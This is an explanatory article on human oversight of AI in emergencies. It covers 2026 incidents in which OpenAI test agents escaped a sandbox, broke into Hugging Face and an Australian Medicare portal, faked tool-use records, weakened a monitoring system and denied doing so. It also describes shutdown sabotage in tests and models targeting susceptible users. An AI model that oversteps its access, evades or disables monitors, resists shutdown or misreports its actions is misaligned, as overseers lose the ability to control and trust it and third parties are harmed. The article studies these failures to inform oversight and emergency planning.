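# Human oversight and decision-making authority over AI systems in emergencies

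## What counts as an AI emergency, and what has happened so far?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence in an emergency depends on who notices that an AI system may be out of its operators' control, who has the authority to stop it, and whether anyone can do so in the hours available. By 2025 researchers had begun to write plans for such events. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed an actual case, in which two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another firm's servers. A narrower, related subject is a government's use of AI to help it make decisions during some other kind of crisis, such as a war.

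An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its makers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights towards the results they want. Anyone with a copy of the weights file and enough computing power can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference. A company that halts inference stops the model from acting, but it still has the weights, as does anyone who copied them.

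An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools, such as running code or using accounts, with little step-by-step instruction. One model can run many agents at once. The developer is the company that trains the model, and a frontier developer is one that builds the most capable general-purpose models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. The deployer is whoever puts the model to use, such as a bank or a ministry. A deployer can usually switch off only its own use, while the developer can cut off every customer who reaches the model through its servers. In the 2026 incidents described below, the developer was also the deployer. The agents were running in training, in testing or on internal coding work, and outsiders mostly learned about the incidents late.

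### What "loss of control" means

The term has no settled definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, applies it to situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 uses a stricter definition, in which general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the Report's definition. A system that escapes its restraints for a week and then stops when engineers shut it off might meet RAND's definition, if the possible consequences were grave enough, but not the Report's.

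Two more common kinds of trouble fall outside both definitions. In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm, and the police can look for that person. In an ordinary malfunction, the system crashes or gives wrong answers, and its owner switches it off. In both cases, somebody can be told to act. In a loss of control, the people nominally in charge may give an order that has no effect, or may not know that one is needed. The categories can overlap, though. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, list plain malfunction among the possible triggers of a loss of control, alongside misalignment, which roughly means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

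Stix and colleagues reviewed the competing definitions, found no consensus, and proposed classifying by degree instead. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes: severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage and is difficult to contain, though containment remains possible, perhaps at great cost.
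- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be, as with human extinction.

The line between Deviation and Bounded follows the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies use to identify national-level events. The boundaries are all approximate, and economic impact is a rough proxy for both axes.

Gruetzemacher divides the cases covered by the Report's definition into those where control is extremely costly to regain and those where regaining it is impossible. In the first case, responders need a plan to contain the system by targeting the data centres, networks and power it depends on, remove the threat before lifting the containment, and then rebuild. No response plan helps in the second, so the useful work is to harden infrastructure beforehand so that control can still be regained, even if doing so is extremely costly. He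 also distinguishes accidental loss of control, in which (for example) many systems interact faster than people can supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it.

Whether an incident counts as a loss of control depends heavily on the definition. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, would count it as a loss of control when a system operates beyond its intended scope or alters a safety constraint without authorisation. Several incidents in 2026 meet that definition, but none of the incidents below comes close to meeting the Report's.

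### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face is a company that runs a site where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security holes. The test ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the models off the internet and out of OpenAI's other systems. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Its technical report on the incident describes the decisions in detail, and several of them came well before the break-in.

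In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another on an internal server and some agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, and they kept using that access for another week. On 4 July, their activity caused a server outage. The investigation uncovered the compromise, and OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the vulnerabilities it had found. When it restarted the tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know the significance of the agents' messages. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

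Between 11 and 13 July, the models broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement, described them as "hyperfocused" on finding the test's solutions, which they had reason to expect Hugging Face might hold. The agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its own training may have accidentally reinforced some of this behaviour.

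Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion itself when its security team used AI models to sift its logs. The team removed the intruder and reported the matter to law enforcement, and the company went public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent but leaves open which model drove it, and supposes it was either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anyone can download. So for several days the team could not have said whether it faced misuse or something else. The commercial AI models it first tried refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the team used a downloadable model on its own machines instead.

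iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI did not notice until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitor flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took full control of one of the underlying machines. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same break-in. OpenAI told the public the next day.

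The president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the administration was monitoring the situation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026), and two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) stated that OpenAI had lost control. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the episode looks more like a Deviation, since the damage was limited and two companies contained it within days. It is hard to classify in Gruetzemacher's scheme because unplanned coordination among agents is one of his examples of an accident, yet these agents also kept finding ways around human controls.

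### The Medicare breach

The Australian case happened earlier but became public later. Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then gained access to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out, in order, the emails and text messages about what happened next, which a minister tabled in parliament in November.

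OpenAI's security team had logged the breach by 12 August, during a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message in a daily sweep at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September, began checking it on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. That day the agency also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-intelligence service, but it did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute were told nine days after the email. The public learned of the breach when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed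 it in a speech at the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

Counting in Australian dates, OpenAI failed to notice and log the breach for up to 54 days, then took another 29 days to tell the agency. The government took nine more days to pass the news to the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI chose to wait the 29 days because, it has explained, it wanted to give agencies a full account once its investigation was complete. It has accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that on 6 October the company conceded to Australian lawmakers that it had botched the handling. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) had published guidance on 11 August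 warning that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in online services quickly and at scale. A month later, the notice of such an event went unread for a day and a half.

By then there was no agent left to stop. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records or kept any lasting access. But the agency could not fix a vulnerability it didn't know about, and for most of the winter anyone else could have found it.

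### Other disclosures

In early September Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it as a base for cheating on tests. OpenAI confirmed the story only after Reuters published it, and *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (Reuters, 2026) records the company's admission that such incidents call for more openness. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that unnamed employees had known for weeks.

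OpenAI has published the most, but other companies have had the same problem. Models from Anthropic and Meta also hacked other companies during cybersecurity testing, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), posted in early August. Several large developers have agreed to show US authorities new models before release, but DW pointed out that this arrangement would not stop a model still in testing.

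On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents working on internal coding tasks had weakened parts of a system built to detect misbehaviour by agents, as CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026) reported. One of the agents later denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This was much less harmful than a break-in at another company, but it may worry emergency planners more. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from monitors, and a developer whose monitors stop raising alerts has to rely on victims to report incidents.

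### Declaring, choosing, carrying out

Each of these cases called for three decisions, whether or not anyone made them deliberately: declaring an emergency, choosing a measure, and carrying it out.

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. At OpenAI on 27 June, whoever was on call had to decide. Under a rule the company has since written, a severe alert pages staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, staff needed a justification to stop. OpenAI also estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this helps only if the person who gets the page acts differently from the staff who answered the June alert.

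Choosing an emergency measure is hard because the narrow option nearly always looks reasonable. In early July OpenAI repaired a server and continued testing, and within days the agents had found another way out. Gruetzemacher groups the alternatives into three classes: isolating a single system, shutting down networks and computing infrastructure, and cutting the power supply while accepting catastrophic damage to bystanders. He favours automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt a stock market, for accidents, and a series of deliberate, authorised steps for adversarial systems. Choosing among these measures requires some idea of how bad the event is and which kind it is, and in mid-July neither company had that information.

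Even a clear order takes time to carry out. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down the affected family of research models and locked its weights. It then found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alert. It is still building tools that would let responders halt every test of a given type at once, or end a run automatically when nobody responds to an alert. OpenAI had the advantage of owning the model and running the tests, while an official who wanted to order the same shutdown on 16 July would not have known which company to call.

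## What makes human oversight meaningful in a crisis?

Human oversight of an AI system is meaningful only if the overseer has the information, time, competence, authority and technical means to change the system's behaviour. Someone who has too little of any one of these can be formally in charge and still have no effect on what the system does. Emergencies tend to reduce several of them at once.

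### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe oversight by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the three usual positions. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each decision. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and intervenes if something looks wrong. A human over the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall performance without following single decisions. That person also sets limits, such as which accounts an agent may use and what must make it stop.

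Approval in the loop depends on people reading what they approve, though it sounds the strictest of the three. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users for permission before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't reading them. The company also paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers worked through a coding session where one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were under evaluation but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude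 Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Anthropic published the numbers to explain why it was handing most approvals to the classifier, and the testers weren't risking their own projects, but neither fact easily explains the decline over a session. More encouragingly, the company's usage data show that when Claude asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections presumably have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people push back when they are asked rarely and the question is large enough to think about.

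### Information

An overseer has to know that something is wrong, and roughly what. Automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's advice, makes this harder even in calm conditions. It leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow its wrong advice.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the classic experiment in the late 1990s. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computerised aid that monitored the instruments. The aid was reliable but not perfect, and everyone had working instruments to check it against. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. *Automation*, an abstract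 from the same research programme, reports that the aid modestly improved performance on all the other events, so removing it would have made performance on those events worse.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with a modern coding agent. The 36 participants, who had some knowledge of Python, each used the agent on six programming tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking overseers how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

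The study also measured how long participants stayed alert after a visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task that had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so its exact size means little, but the drop should worry anyone who restarts a system after an incident and counts on staff to stay alert.

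When humans lose control of an AI system, it may also tamper with the evidence of what it did. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion found agents faking records of their tool use and trying to alter transcript logs, according to a letter US Representative Greg Casar sent to OpenAI (Casar, 2026). Casar also notes that none of the roughly 1,200 agents involved alerted a human. An overseer who relied on those logs alone would have been misled about what happened.

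### Time

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify and engage targets automatically or with an operator's consent. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The Patriot crew had the authority to refuse to fire, but they lacked the time and information to find a reason to do so.

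Earlier studies disagree on whether time pressure raises or lowers reliance on automation, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Stuck on Suggestions*. In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside them. Half of the images came with a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer on its advice. The time limit did not make such switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, because hurried experts moved their estimates further towards the AI's.

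Oversight also depends on how much effort it takes to correct the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct mistaken AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. Some checks also cannot be done faster. In the programming study, people who found the hidden defect had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it had spent 5.8 minutes.

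### Competence

The person on duty at night is seldom the one who knows the system best. Automation makes this worse over time, because people who no longer do the routine work lose the practice they would need to take over when the automation fails. Dissanayake and colleagues trace this point to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it one of the "ironies of automation" in the 1980s. In their own data, beginners at Python resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

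*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment comparing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and performance in practice rounds.

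The paper cautiously credits military education for the cadets' greater resistance to bad advice. But the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT had made most people familiar with AI. The cadets were also far better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. The result shows that some groups resist bad advice better than others, but it doesn't show how much of the difference training can produce.

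Competence also includes knowing when to accept the machine's advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's identification of it, which Kahn and colleagues describe as correct. In their own experiment, Kahn and colleagues counted a rejection of correct advice in about 45% of trials in both groups. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

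Laboratory studies may make overseers look worse than they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on paid online workers who had no stake in or knowledge of what they were judging, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is the best reason for optimism about trained emergency staff. But few people have yet had the job of stopping an AI system that resists, so there is little relevant experience to draw on.

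### Authority

An overseer who may only recommend a stop depends on someone else having the time and competence to decide. On 27 June 2026, an alert at OpenAI reached people who could have acted, but they advised continuing the run, and it continued. Casar's letter cites a second warning on 5 July, after which the company again let its evaluations continue.

A mistaken stop does more damage in a crisis, and people expect to be held personally responsible for it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. By that logic, an engineer who halts an expensive training run over a false alarm can expect more trouble than one who, like everyone else, fails to act on a real alarm. A written right to stop a run does not remove this incentive. Making stopping the default comes closer, because the engineer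 then has to justify continuing. OpenAI moves in this direction in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), promising clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, in addition to the 30-minute limit for clearing a severe alert.

### Technical means

The last condition is that the control works and the operator knows what it will do. On 2 April 2003, ten days after the Tornado was lost, a different Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, reconstructs the event in *Army of None* (2018). The radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to fire.

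Stopping a system can also go wrong because the operators misjudge the fault. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software that it had installed on only seven of its eight servers, and the eighth began sending unwanted orders into the market. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. The firm made over four million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Its systems had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had set these up as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight's staff had full authority to stop their own system and strong reasons to do so, but no written procedure for it.

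### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

European law comes close to turning these conditions into duties. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
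- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or body, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the articles cover information, competence, authority and technical means, but neither requires that overseers have a minimum amount of time to act.

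None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety law, such as medical devices. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which discusses the proposal, lists human oversight among the duties that would be delayed.

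Even if Article 14 had been in force, it would not have covered OpenAI's tests, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The article's provision on automation bias may also achieve less than intended. In the programming study, participants completed three tasks and then saw which of their solutions had failed. Their detection of hidden defects rose from 28% to 51%, which may be partly due to practice, but their confidence matched their results no better than before. Telling people about their errors may help them catch more without helping them recognize when they are about to miss one.

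### Can oversight rules do harm?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks that laws of this kind can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, for the reasons that the automation-bias experiments show. He also argued that the policies lend legitimacy to systems that should never have been in use. An agency can adopt a faulty or contested algorithm, point to the official who is able to override it, and blame that official when it fails. Green would instead put the burden on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and the public would then have a say through a democratic process.

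A developer that assures a regulator that its on-call staff can stop any run in an emergency is making the kind of promise Green distrusts, unless it can also show how long its last few drills took.

There are decent replies to Green's argument. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), argue that people in a loop do more than correct errors. They may be there to keep a service going when the machine fails, to answer for a decision, or to slow things down, and a law should state which of these purposes the person serves. Someone who is bad at catching AI errors may still be good at slowing a decision down. The results for cadets and working experts also suggest that Green's first claim is too sweeping, at least for trained people with something at stake. Removing a weak overseer also does not by itself create a strong institution, which matters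 a good deal when the emergency is already under way.

Green seems right about streams of routine approvals, where the Anthropic data are about as bad as he would have predicted. His case is weaker against a rarely used power to halt a system, provided someone has tested that it works. A government or company that wanted to hand part of the emergency decision to a rule would also need what he asks for, which is evidence and public justification in advance.

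### How much happens before anyone can step in

Suppose an agent takes one action every five seconds. A monitor flags it, the alert takes ten minutes to reach a person who understands it, and deciding to stop the agent takes another hour because several people have to agree. If the stop then works instantly, the agent takes 840 actions in the 70 minutes after the alert. A group of 100 such agents would take 84,000.

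The table compares this with three other arrangements. In the second row, responders must pause the system if they don't clear the alert within 30 minutes, which is similar to OpenAI's new rule.

| Arrangement | Delay after the alert | Actions by one agent | Actions by 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people must agree to stop | 70 minutes | 840 | 84,000 |
| Pause unless cleared within 30 minutes | 40 minutes | 480 | 48,000 |
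| On-call person may stop alone, after 5 minutes' thought | 15 minutes | 180 | 18,000 |
| Automatic pause | 30 seconds | 6 | 600 |

Faster paging alone would not fix the first arrangement. Even if the alert reached someone at once, each agent could still take 720 actions during the hour of deliberation. Real delays can also be longer than those in this example. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI took about five and a half hours from the alert to stop the first runs. At the example's pace, each agent would take about 4,000 actions in that time.

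Most actions in such a count are harmless, so it measures opportunities for damage rather than damage itself. If one action in 200 is hard to undo, the 100 agents take 420 such actions while people confer, compared with three before an automatic pause. The timing of the first serious one matters most. If it comes after 20 minutes, a lone responder with authority to act prevents it, but the 30-minute rule does not. If it comes within the first minute or two, only an automatic pause is fast enough to prevent it.

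The example supports pre-delegated authority, meaning permission given in advance to a named person or an automatic mechanism to act when stated conditions are met. Naming a person removes most of the hour-long delay, but the alert still takes ten minutes to reach them, and they may be as unsure as the staff on call in June. An automatic mechanism removes nearly all of the delay, but it also acts on false alarms.

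A third possibility, which gets less attention than it deserves, is to slow the system down. An agent limited to one action a minute would take 70 actions during the 70-minute delay rather than 840. A developer could also let routine actions proceed and require approval only for irreversible ones, so that people face fewer requests and have more reason to read them. Both options make the product less useful, which is presumably why they are unpopular.

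In its statement of 26 August 2026 on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was building monitoring with tiered responses and that the end goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It also told two members of Congress, Casar and Doris Matsui, in a letter that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", as Reuters reported on 3 September in *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Casar had called the reply insufficient on 2 September.

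Automatic shutdown is a sensible aim, but it depends on the monitor that triggers it. Before the incident, OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The software covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the tests from which the agents escaped, so an automatic shutdown that relied on it would not have triggered in July. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. By October, though, it had to report that two agents had weakened part of a monitoring system. A shutdown that relies on the monitor's alerts would not stop an agent that had disabled the monitor. It would help more if losing contact with the monitor also triggered the shutdown.

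### The flash crash and its circuit breakers

Stock markets faced this problem earlier and settled on automatic pauses. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with American share prices already down, one investment firm began selling futures worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling program adjusted its pace to trading volume, without regard to price or time. According to a joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, fast trading programs bought some of these contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves, which raised trading volume and made the selling program sell faster. The main share indices fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes.

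At 2:45:28 pm an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The pause was too short for a committee to meet, and probably too short for anyone to identify the cause.

Individual shares had no such protection. The market-wide halts in place at the time required a fall of at least 10%, and the market fell by less than that. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules, but other exchanges didn't, so orders could go to exchanges with few buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those of moments before, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but there is no equivalent remedy once an AI system has copied itself or published stolen data.

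Regulators extended the automatic pauses within weeks. A share whose price moved 10% in five minutes would stop trading for five minutes on every exchange. Moving price limits later replaced this rule. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for the whole market. Since 2013, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 has stopped trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. A 7% fall triggered a halt four times in March 2020. The rules for individual securities worked badly on 24 August 2015, when they produced 1,278 halts, many in exchange-traded funds, whose prices were harder to establish while trading kept stopping.

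AI developers can copy the principle of automatic trading halts more easily than the trigger. A share price is a single public number that every exchange can see, but a monitor has to infer from an agent's behaviour that it is out of control. A market pause causes little disruption and is easily reversed, and the same is true of pausing a coding agent for five minutes. Halting a system that helps to run a hospital or a power grid might be more disruptive, so its designers would need a safe fallback before they could let anything stop it automatically.

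### Does a rule set in advance count as human oversight?

Limits that people set in advance can arguably count as meaningful oversight, and they may be the only kind available at machine speed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions that philosophers use to decide whether people have meaningful control of a system. Under "tracking", the system's behaviour has to respond to human reasons. Under "tracing", someone must be able to follow that behaviour back to a person who understood it and could influence it. A trading circuit breaker can meet both conditions, because its threshold reflects a human view of when trading has stopped making sense, and named officials chose that threshold and can change it. A study of software developers who work with agents, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), also supports counting advance decisions as oversight.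 It found that developers begin to exercise oversight as early as configuration and planning, before the agent has done anything.

The opposing answer is that oversight means judging the case at hand, which a rule cannot do because the people who write it will not foresee every emergency. The market halts in place in 2010 were set by people in advance, and they did not trigger on the day of the crash. On this view, someone who set a threshold two years ago and has since changed jobs is not overseeing the system. Article 14 is closer to this view because it refers to oversight by people while a system is in use. It lets makers build oversight measures into the system, which could include an automatic stop, but the overseer would still have to be there. American policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is compatible with either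 view.

The Patriot missile system's shootdown of an F/A-18 suggests a way to narrow the disagreement. There, too, people had left a decision to a machine in advance. That decision was whether to fire, and a pilot died as a result. A rule that makes a system stop needs less justification than one that makes it act, as long as stopping is safe and people can reverse it. The rule also needs someone responsible for reviewing each time it is used and each time it fails to trigger. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code works roughly this way. It refuses some actions outright, such as sending secrets outside the user's environment, and hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

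An overseer has more time to decide whether to restart a system than whether to stop it. Once the system has stopped, the overseer can find out what happened and call in people who understand it. OpenAI had that time in early July 2026, but restarted its tests before the people in charge understood what the agents were doing.

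## Who finds out first, and how sure must they be before acting?

The first evidence that an AI system is out of control is usually on its developer's servers. The developer has the monitors, the activity logs and the model's written reasoning, and it uses its strongest models before outsiders can. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. OpenAI had signs of trouble in late May 2026, while Hugging Face, the eventual victim, had nothing to notice until July.

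An organization can have evidence of an incident before it understands what the evidence means. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing.

Governments have several sources of information, but none would tell an official what an agent is currently doing on a company's test servers. Security agencies watch official networks, victims report break-ins to the police, and employees can come forward. Several large developers have agreed to show US authorities new models before release. California also receives confidential summaries, normally every three months, of how large frontier developers assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally.

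### Seven warning signs

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed seven warning signs for AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The paper borrows a method that US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts write down in advance what preparations for an attack would look like, then record actual sightings. The paper does not sort the signs by who could see them, but we can infer much of this from the evidence each sign leaves.

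| Sign | Meaning | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to cooperate | Mainly the developer, from gaps in the model's recorded reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploiting susceptible users, operators or other AI systems | Whoever holds the logs of many conversations |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | A user who can check the facts, or an outside tester |
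| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | The system's operator, or an outside tester |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Gaining access, permissions or other resources beyond set limits | The owner of the system entered, and the developer |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Deployers and users, often after release |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less safe or truthful | Outsiders who repeat the same tests, but only the developer sees unlogged retraining |

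An outsider is most likely to catch unauthorised resource acquisition, because it leaves traces on other people's machines, such as unexpected network connections. Hugging Face caught it this way. Services Australia might have too, but it learned of the June intrusion from an email in September.

Outside researchers can look for other signs by experimenting on released models. In tests by Palisade Research that the paper describes, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it for every model. These experiments show what a model can do but do not establish what it is doing now. They may also make models look safer than they are, because OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models behaved covertly less often when aware of being tested.

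Manipulation may be hardest for outsiders to detect. Another study in the paper found that even if only 2% of users are susceptible, models can learn to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Each user sees only their own conversation, and a tester will mostly see the good behaviour.

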